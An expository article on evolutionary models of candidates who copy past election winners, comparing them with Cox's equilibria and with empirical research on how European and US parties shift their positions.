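Duverger's Law is the tendency of plurality rule to produce two-party systems. Tomlinson and colleagues see the two clusters as reminiscent of this law, since their model doesn't explicitly reward forming two groups. But the law is about how many parties compete, and the model fixes the number of candidates. With five candidates and two equal clusters, 62.5% of elections have three candidates from one cluster and two from the other, so members of the same cluster compete against each other. In the model, positions move to the centre when only two candidates run, as is usual in a two-party system.

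### Changing the assumptions

Tomlinson and colleagues also model candidates who sometimes ignore past winners. Each candidate takes a random position with a small probability ε and copies a winner otherwise. The random positions prevent exact convergence, but with two, three or four candidates the population gets arbitrarily close to the centre if ε is small enough, even if no candidates start near it. This does not happen with five or more candidates.

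With two candidates, the share of winners to the left of *x* approaches

[1 − 4*x*ε(1 − ε) − √(1 − 8*x*ε(1 − ε))]/[4(1 − ε)²].

If 1% of candidates in two-candidate elections choose their positions at random, only about one winner in 15,000 ends up outside (0.4, 0.6). A candidate outside this interval can win only if the other is outside it too, which almost always means that both chose at random. With three candidates, the share of winners outside any interval around the centre is eventually at most three times the share of candidates who choose at random, or 3% in this example.

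The bound for four candidates is much weaker. From an even start, it guarantees that fewer than 10% of winners will be outside (0.4, 0.6) only if fewer than about one in 67,500 candidates is a random entrant. In simulations, though, the results look much the same with 1% random entrants as with none.

Other changes to the model have been studied only in simulations. These covered three uneven but symmetric distributions of voters, one with most voters near the centre and two with voters concentrated on both sides of it. The pattern was the same for all three, although the two clusters for five candidates were much closer to the middle when most voters were near the centre. The pattern also stayed the same when candidates could copy winners from the last two or three generations.

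Copying errors have a larger effect. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.07, the population still gathered at the centre with up to four candidates per election, but not with five or more. When the standard deviation was 0.1, the population formed a single central cluster even with six candidates. In individual runs with six or more candidates, clusters could move, split or die out.

Elections can also have different numbers of candidates, with everyone copying from the same pool of winners. If nobody stands outside (1/4, 3/4), the density at the centre is multiplied by the weighted average of the factors in the table. For example, if some elections have three candidates and the rest have five, the density grows when more than 3/7 of elections have three. In the simulations, the outcome also changes gradually with the mixture. The population gathers at the centre if enough elections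 have three or four candidates, and the two clusters move further apart as the proportion of five-candidate elections increases.

When candidates copied the winner and the runner-up equally often, elections with three or four candidates produced two clusters, as elections with five usually do when candidates copy only winners. Flanking is again the cause. If everyone stands between 1/4 and 3/4, a flanked centrist never finishes in the top two, because the leftmost and rightmost candidates both get more votes. Others therefore copy a centrist only after an outright win, and half of all copying now goes to runners-up. This halves the growth factor of the density at the centre, from 3/2 to 3/4 with three candidates and from 1 to 1/2 with four. When candidates copied the top three, the population did not seem to gather at particular points.

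Convergence to the centre with three or four candidates therefore depends on candidates copying only winners. Candidates who also copied strong runners-up would help to keep the population's positions apart.

### Cox's equilibria and tied positions

Earlier work on elections with more than two candidates mostly looked for Nash equilibria. In 1987, the political scientist Gary Cox studied candidates who want the largest possible lead over their strongest rival, with voters spread evenly. With an odd number of candidates, three or more, he found no equilibrium in which each chooses a definite position. With an even number *k* greater than two, the only such equilibrium puts candidates in pairs at 1/*k*, 3/*k* and so on up to (*k* − 1)/*k*. Four candidates stand in pairs at 1/4 and 3/4, like the four shops on Hotelling's street, and six stand in pairs at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. So Cox found no equilibrium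 with more than two candidates all at the centre, whereas three or four candidates who copy past winners do gather there.

Osborne showed in his 1993 article that Cox's equilibria depend on voters being evenly spread. In an equilibrium with four candidates, each must get a quarter of the vote. Each pair must draw as many votes from its left as from its right, or one of the two could move towards the larger side and win. The pairs must therefore stand at the two quartiles of the voter distribution, and the point halfway between them must be the median. If the quartiles are 0.2 and 0.7 and the median is 0.4, the halfway point is 0.45, so there is no equilibrium.

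He proved that for almost every single-peaked distribution of voters, no such equilibrium exists for three or more candidates who want the largest margin. Osborne (1995) concludes in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule* that simply adding candidates to Hotelling's model tells us little about elections with many candidates. The copying model still gives predictions in these cases, though only from simulations.

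Cox's result also depends on how votes are divided among candidates who share a position. He assumed an equal split. Tomlinson and colleagues compare this with a left–right rule, in which one of the candidates, chosen at random, gets all the votes from the left and another gets all the votes from the right. This rule represents candidates whose positions differ very slightly, in random order.

When three candidates all stand at 1/2, the equal split gives each a third of the vote, and one who moves to 0.49 gets 49.5% and wins. Under the left–right rule, two of the candidates at 1/2 get half the vote each and the other gets nothing, so each of the three has a 1/3 chance of winning. One who moves to 0.49 still gets 49.5%, but loses to the candidate who gets the entire right half. With three candidates, there is no equilibrium under the equal split and exactly one under the left–right rule, with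 everyone at the centre.

The left–right rule also adds many equilibria for larger numbers:

- For any number of candidates, all of them stand at 1/2.
- For four or more, half stand at *x* and half at 1 − *x*, where *x* can be any point between 1/4 and 1/2. If the number is odd, the extra candidate can join either side.
- For five or more, one candidate stands at 1/2 and the others divide as evenly as possible between 1/4 and 3/4.
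- For any even number, Cox's pairs remain an equilibrium.

The rule for ties does not affect the replicator dynamics if the starting distribution has no concentrations at single points, because two candidates then share a position with probability zero. The rule can matter when candidates copy winners from a small set of real elections. If there were only 50 winners to copy, all at different positions, at least two candidates would copy the same winner in about 19% of five-candidate elections, and they would share a position unless they copied slightly inaccurately.

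The dynamics also show which equilibria are likely to arise. With five candidates and the left–right rule, everyone standing at the centre is an equilibrium, but the population does not converge to it from any symmetric starting distribution in which no single position is held by a positive share of candidates. It does converge if more than about 87% of candidates start at exactly the centre, 1/2. A centrist wins when all five candidates are centrists, and also when four are, because the fifth loses to the centrist who gets the opposite half of the vote. Above the 87% threshold, such elections are common enough to raise the share at the centre in every generation.

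The same kind of argument applies to pairs of positions such as 0.45 and 0.55. If more than about 94% of candidates start at these two points, in equal numbers, the population converges to them. With five or more candidates, this can happen for any pair *x* and 1 − *x* with *x* between 1/4 and 1/2, so there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Parties that start with such a pair of established positions could keep them indefinitely.

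### What remains unproved

With two candidates, the one closer to 1/2 wins whether or not the starting distribution is symmetric. With more candidates, a lopsided start can reverse the result. If everyone starts between 0 and 1/2, the rightmost candidate gets more than half the votes and wins, however many candidates there are. With five candidates who start evenly spread over this half, the share below 0.4 drops from 80% to 33% and then to 0.4%, so the population gathers at the centre. The result for five or more candidates therefore cannot hold for every starting distribution. The gathering at the centre is fragile, because small copying errors would put some candidates to the right of 1/2, and central candidates would again have rivals on both sides.

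Tomlinson and colleagues also note that nobody has proved in general where the population ends up with five or more candidates, or why eight candidates behave differently. Their theorems cover only one dimension of policy, voters who are evenly spread and always back the nearest candidate, and a fixed number of candidates who care only about winning.

Later studies relax some of these assumptions, but they do not extend the theorems because they replace winner-copying with something else. *A computational model of spatial politics* (2026) models parties that take small steps in two policy dimensions to increase their vote share. Two parties adopt the consensus position on both issues even if voters form two separate groups, whereas four parties end up in coalitions whose policies differ from the consensus. In *Candidate Voter Dynamics* (2025), voters' opinions change while candidates adjust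 their positions, and greater open-mindedness among voters drives the candidates apart. In *Sequential Candidate Entry* (2026), potential candidates decide in turn whether to run, which determines the number of candidates.

*Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) drops the assumption that voters always back their favourite. Voters see a poll and then choose the ballot most likely to matter. If the two leaders are far enough ahead of the rest, everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer after a single revision, as in a runoff election. This explains Duverger's Law more directly than the two clusters do, because it reduces the number of serious contenders.

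Such voters, or an actual runoff, do not help centrist candidates if everyone stands between 1/4 and 3/4. The more central of the two finalists wins, but a flanked centrist never becomes a finalist. A centrist who is not flanked gets more than half the votes in the first round, so the density at the centre changes by the same factor, *k*(1/2)^(*k*−2), and still shrinks with five or more candidates.

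## Whether real parties copy winners

Winning positions can spread by imitation only if parties move towards positions that have won and a party's position affects its chance of winning. If voters ignore positions, parties can keep copying winners without moving in any particular direction. Political scientists have tested both conditions, though rarely together.

Most of the evidence comes from the Manifesto Project, whose coders classify the sentences of parties' election programmes. A party's score is the percentage of right-wing statements minus the percentage of left-wing ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100. The scores cover many countries over several decades, but voters may not see a party the way its manifesto presents it. In 2019 James Adams and colleagues compared different measures of parties' policy shifts and found them uncorrelated, so some of the weak effects below may be due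 to poor measurement.

### How parties react to defeat

If parties copy winners, losers should move more than winners. Somer-Topcu (2009), in *Timely Decisions*, examined 1,384 changes of position by 165 parties in 23 democracies between the Second World War and 1998. When the previous election was less than two years earlier, parties that had lost votes moved by 15.7 points on average, and those that had gained votes moved by 10.3. After four years or more, the averages were 12.4 and 12.6. The effect of losing votes was no longer statistically significant after about 32 months, which is shorter than many parliamentary terms. Even parties that had just gained votes moved a long way, so most of the movement has some other cause.

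These figures measure how far parties moved, not in which direction. Ian Budge proposed in 1994 that parties repeat their last move if they gained votes and reverse it if they lost, much like win-stay, lose-shift in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Later studies found no robust evidence that past results determine direction in this way. However, Margalit, Slough and Ting found in *After Defeat* that governing parties in advanced democracies tended to undo their pre-election shifts, particularly after losing office. They also found that defeated parties became less likely to run on a centrist platform. This is evidence against copying winners. In a two-candidate race the winner is the one nearer the median voter, so a loser who copied the winner would move towards the centre.

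Abou-Chadi and Stoetzer (2020), in *How Parties React to Voter Transitions*, asked instead whether parties move towards the rivals that took their voters. They combined manifestos with surveys of how people had voted in consecutive elections, covering 72 parties in ten Western European countries between 1970 and 2017. They estimate that a party that loses 20% of its voters to a rival 25 points to its right then moves 3.6 points towards that rival. Labour and the Conservatives were roughly 25 points apart in 2010.

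Only parties whose total vote had fallen by more than 5.9% of its previous level moved towards the rival that had taken their voters. Such a party moved 1.2 points if it lost 5% of its voters to the rival, 3.5 points if it lost 15% and 8.2 points if it lost 40%. The shift grows with the loss, as under proportional imitation, but the statistical model assumes a roughly proportional response, so the estimates cannot confirm that rule.

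This is the best evidence that parties copy success at home, but they may copy rivals that did not win. In the German election of 2017, about a million voters left Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats for the radical-right AfD. Merkel said that evening that her party wanted to win them back. The Christian Democrats had still won the most votes, so if they copied only winners, they would have kept their own positions.

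Adams and Somer-Topcu (2009), in *Policy Adjustment by Parties in Response to Rival Parties’ Policy Shifts*, concluded from data on 25 democracies that parties tend to shift in the same direction as their rivals did. This could also happen without copying, because a change in public opinion can move several parties at once. Ibenskas and Polk found that parties adjust to both their own supporters and the wider public on seven issues, according to Lund University's summary, *Do political parties in Western Europe listen to their voters*. Abou-Chadi and Stoetzer's result holds when they control for shifts in public opinion.

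### Copying governments abroad

Parties can also copy winners in other countries. Tony Blair's Labour Party adopted tougher policies on crime and welfare after Bill Clinton won the US presidency in 1992 as a "New Democrat". *Party Policy Diffusion* (Böhmelt, Ezrow and colleagues, 2016) examines whether this is common, using data on 215 parties in 26 European democracies from 1977 to 2010. The study rescaled positions to a range of 1 to 10 and estimated how each party's position depended on the positions of parties that had recently governed in other countries, including junior coalition partners.

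If all foreign governing parties stood one unit further to the right, a party would move 0.08 units to the right in the first year and 0.34 units in the long run, compared with one unit if it fully copied them. Each domestic rival had more influence than each foreign governing party, but an average party had only about five domestic rivals, compared with 22 governing parties abroad. The same shift by all domestic rivals therefore had a smaller effect, about 0.03 units in the first year.

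Böhmelt and colleagues controlled for each party's fixed tendency and for changes that affected all parties in the same year, but a shift in opinion in only some countries could still look like copying. They found no separate effect of foreign parties from the same ideological bloc, which suggests that success mattered more to parties than shared ideology. *Why Dominant Governing Parties Are Cross-Nationally Influential* reports that the most visible foreign governments, those with concentrated power, had the most influence.

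In a follow-up, *Follow the Foreign Leader*, the same researchers asked whether copying foreign governing parties wins votes. They first estimated that a party one unit closer to the average foreign governing party is 0.66 units closer to its own country's median voter. They then used these predicted distances to explain vote shares in 317 cases of a party contesting an election. A party gained 1.3 percentage points for each unit closer to the median, and therefore about 0.87 points for each unit closer to the average foreign governing party. Parties were on average 0.77 units away from that foreign position, so closing the gap completely would gain a party about 0.7 points.

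The gain is small and uncertain, because the main estimate of the effect of distance from the median is significant only at the 10% level. The link between foreign governments and the domestic median may not reflect copying. Median voters in these countries have similar positions, and governing parties are often near the centre, so a moderate party will be close to both foreign governments and its own median voter even if it knows nothing about foreign politics.

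### Does copying the radical right win votes?

Mainstream parties in Western Europe are a better test of whether positions win votes, because many have changed position in response to a successful rival. Abou-Chadi and Krause (2018) found that mainstream parties adjust their policies when a radical-right challenger does well.

The spatial model predicts that a middle party weakens the radical right by moving right, even if the move wins it no extra votes. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and choose the nearest of three parties, at 40, 60 and 90. The radical right party at 90 gets everyone above 75, or 25% of the vote. If the middle party moves from 60 to 70, the dividing line moves to 80 and the radical party's share falls to 20%. The middle party still gets 25%, because its share is half the distance between its two rivals.

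Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi (2022), in *Does accommodation work?*, examined more than 350 mainstream party strategies in 108 elections from 1976 to 2017. When mainstream parties took a tougher line on immigration, the change in the radical right's vote share was close to zero. Surveys from 70 elections showed more voters switching both to and from the radical right, which gained more than it lost. This net gain was not statistically significant over the whole period, but it was by the 2010s.

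Only one of many checks showed a significant fall in radical-right support. That check covered parties that had not yet had an electoral breakthrough. The fall was small, and the other tests of such parties did not confirm it.

Krause and colleagues looked at elections of all kinds, but a tougher position on immigration might have more effect when voters care most about the issue. *When everyone talks about migration* (Schwörer, Engler and Fernández-García, 2026) therefore examines 14 elections in 11 countries, all held when immigration and terrorism ranked among voters' main concerns. Nine of the 15 mainstream parties that visibly shifted to the right lost, on net, more than 5% of their previous voters to the radical right, compared with three of the 22 that did not shift.

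The shifts may not have caused the losses. A party that expects to lose voters to the radical right has the most reason to move towards it, so the expected losses could have caused the shifts. There were also exceptions, such as the Austrian People's Party, which shifted right in 2017 and won voters from the radical right.

Schwörer and colleagues report that other studies reached different conclusions. Thesen (2025) found that a tougher position is associated with slower growth in the radical right's vote after accounting for news coverage of immigration. Hjorth and Larsen found in a survey experiment that Denmark's Social Democrats could attract anti-immigration voters by moving right, though other voters might leave for parties further left. Etzerodt and Kongshøj found no such gain from the radical-right Danish People's Party in the 2019 election. An experiment by Turnbull-Dugarte, Bailey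 and Devine (2025) suggests that the strategy loses centre-left parties votes.

The disagreement is partly about what a shift does besides changing a party's position. Talking more about immigration can make it more important to voters, many of whom trust the radical right most on that issue, and can make radical positions seem normal. If so, voters respond to a campaign's topic as well as to their distance from each party, and the calculation with parties at 40, 60 and 90 leaves out the larger effect. *Time to reset!*, a policy brief from the German political foundation FES, describes a cycle in which mainstream parties move right, fail to win voters back, and move further right once public opinion has followed them. A party that learned from its own results would stop repeating a move that had failed.

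### Moderate candidates in the United States

In the United States, research on how candidates' positions relate to winning usually compares moderate with extreme candidates. In a 2015 study of primaries for the House of Representatives from 1980 to 2010, Andrew Hall compared parties whose more extreme candidate had narrowly won the primary with parties whose more extreme candidate had narrowly lost. Nominating the extreme candidate lowered the party's general-election vote share by about 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points.

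In a 2020 article, Stephen Utych found that moderates had long had an advantage in congressional elections, but that in recent elections moderate and extreme candidates were equally likely to win. His result is compatible with Hall's if the advantage shrank, since Hall's estimate is an average over three decades.

In the copying model, moderate positions spread if moderates win more often. If every position wins equally often, the replicator equation leaves the mix of positions unchanged, apart from chance. Winners in safe districts are poor models for candidates elsewhere, because they may owe their seats to party loyalty rather than to their positions.

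### Other ways in which parties could adapt

In several models, parties have limited information but do not copy past winners. In Kollman, Miller and Page's 1992 model, two parties learn about voters only from opinion polls. The losing party tests possible platforms and runs on the best it finds. The researchers tried three search methods, including one that creates new platforms from the most successful earlier ones. All three moved the parties' platforms closer together. But in elections with many issues, a challenger could fail to find a platform that beat a well-placed incumbent.

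In Laver's 2005 model, several parties each follow one of four rules of thumb. A "Sticker" never moves, and an "Aggregator" takes the average position of its supporters. A "Hunter" continues in the same direction after gaining support, and otherwise turns round and picks a random new direction. A "Predator" moves towards the largest party, which is the closest of the four rules to copying winners. Böhmelt and colleagues report that in similar later work by Laver and Sergenti, successful rules push parties towards the centre, but not necessarily all the way.

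Fowler and Laver then held a tournament of such rules, modelled on Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one follow-up, new parties were more likely to adopt rules that had won more votes, so selection acted on rules instead of positions. The same rule won both the tournament and the follow-up. It copied the positions of successful rivals, but stayed put when it was doing well enough and avoided attacking parties that used the same rule. So copying can be a good strategy for one party, even when others search for positions on their own.

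Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray studied two parties that learn by trial and error. The winner keeps its platform and the loser tries another. If both parties start at 30 on a line from 0 to 100, with the median voter at 50, candidates who only copy winners would stay at 30 forever. In the trial-and-error model, the loser eventually tries something like 40 and wins, and the other party then has to find a position even closer to 50. The winning position can only move closer to the median, and eventually reaches it.

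Laslier and Goktuna apply replicator dynamics to politicians' motives. In their model, each of two parties contains opportunists, who want only the rewards of office, and militants, who care about policy. The shares of the two types change over time, so a party can change course because different people run it.

In *A computational model of spatial politics*, Christopher Campbell and Graeme Ackland borrow a method from statistical physics. A party tries a small random step and keeps it if it wins more votes. If the step loses votes, the party still keeps it with a probability that falls as the loss grows:

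e^((new vote − old vote)/*T*).

The volatility *T* makes parties move more randomly, as temperature does with particles. When parties could pass one another on a line with evenly spread voters, their average distance from the centre was 0.07 with two parties, 0.34 with three and 0.37 with four. In the copying model, three or four candidates gather at the centre instead. The results differ because these parties respond to how many votes they get, while candidates who copy winners respond only to who won.

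| Model | What a party does | What it predicts that copying winners does not |
|---|---|---|
| Kollman, Miller and Page | The loser tests platforms in polls | Parties find positions that nobody has used |
| Laver's Hunter | Repeats successful moves and turns after a failure | Parties never settle |
| Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray | The winner stays and the loser tries something else | The median wins even if nobody starts there |
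| Laslier and Goktuna | Attracts opportunists or militants | A party's motives change |
| *A computational model of spatial politics* | Takes small steps, mostly towards more votes | Three or four parties stay apart |

The European evidence does not clearly favour one of these models. Parties move more after recent defeats, as the trial-and-error model predicts, but winners move too. Evidence that past results affect the direction of movement is weak, which counts against a simple Hunter rule. Movement towards rivals who took a party's voters fits copying better than blind search, though a party that polls its former supporters might move the same way.

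### Why parties stay apart

Copying winners explains some of the movement of parties, but it does not explain the distance between them well. It predicts that two candidates will both end up at the median, and that candidates will stay apart only when five or more run or when they also copy runners-up. But the Democrats and Republicans stay apart even though their elections usually have only two serious candidates.

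Partial copying is easier to reconcile with parties staying apart. Suppose two parties would stand at 30 and 70 without copying, and foreign governments stand at 50. If each party closes 34% of its gap with those governments, as in Böhmelt and colleagues' long-run estimate, the parties end up at about 37 and 63, which narrows the distance between them by about a third. But this doesn't explain why they would stand at 30 and 70 without copying.

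**Policy motives** offer one reason. Donald Wittman and John Roemer studied parties that want to win in order to carry out their policies. Such parties still meet at the median voter's position if they know exactly where it is, but not if they are unsure. Suppose the median is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60, and one party wants policy as far left as possible while the other wants it as far right as possible. In equilibrium they stand at 40 and 60, and each wins half the time. If the left party moved to 50, it would win 75% of the time, but the average policy would move from 50 to 52.5, farther from what it wants. Candidates who copied winners would be drawn to 50, since a candidate there beats one at any other position more than half the time.

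Smaller parties seem to be the clearest case of parties that don't copy winners. Bischof and Wagner discuss the finding that mainstream parties follow shifts in the median voter's position, while communist, green and radical-right parties do not. The usual explanation is that these smaller parties care more about policy than about winning office and are run by activists.

Primaries and activists also pull parties away from the median. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and two parties divide them at 50, the parties' median supporters are at 25 and 75. Candidates must satisfy these supporters first. Margalit and colleagues found that governing parties changed position less when more people had a vote in choosing the leader, which suggests that members can keep a party from moving.

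Campbell and Ackland add activists by giving voters more weight the further they are from the centre. On a line this has little effect on two parties, because extra weight on both sides leaves the median where it was. It matters more if people abstain when no party is close to them. In their model, a voter at distance *d* from the nearest party votes with probability

1/(1 + *d*²)^τ,

where a higher τ means more abstention. With voters spread evenly from −1 to 1 and no activists, two vote-seeking parties stay together at 0 as long as τ is at most 1. Above that, a voter at the edge is less than half as likely to vote for a party at the centre as a voter at the centre is. Moving outwards then gains more supporters than it loses to the rival. At τ = 2 the parties settle at about −0.28 and 0.28.

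Adding activists as well moves the parties further apart than the two effects would separately. Campbell and Ackland found that lower turnout went with more polarisation across 85 countries between 1993 and 2020 (correlation −0.22). That accounts for only about 5% of the variation between countries, and the causation could run either way.

**The threat of entry** can keep two parties apart even if both care only about votes. If both stand at 50, a newcomer at 49 gets 49.5% of the vote and wins. If they stand at 25 and 75, a newcomer gets at most 25% wherever it stands, and no other pair of positions limits it to less. This assumes that a new party can form right next to an established one, but Campbell and Ackland object that new parties generally form far from existing ones.

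In the copying model, simulated candidates formed two clusters, near 25 and 75, when five or more ran. Primaries and the threat of entry also lead parties to these positions, so finding real parties there would not show that they copy winners. The number of candidates is more informative, because the copying model predicts separation only in crowded races, while primaries and the threat of entry can also separate two parties.

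Primaries can also keep parties apart even when candidates copy winners. Suppose two candidates run in each party's primary and copy past winners of that primary. The candidate closer to the party's median supporter wins, so one party's candidates gather at 25 and the other's at 75, for the same reason that two general-election candidates gather at 50.
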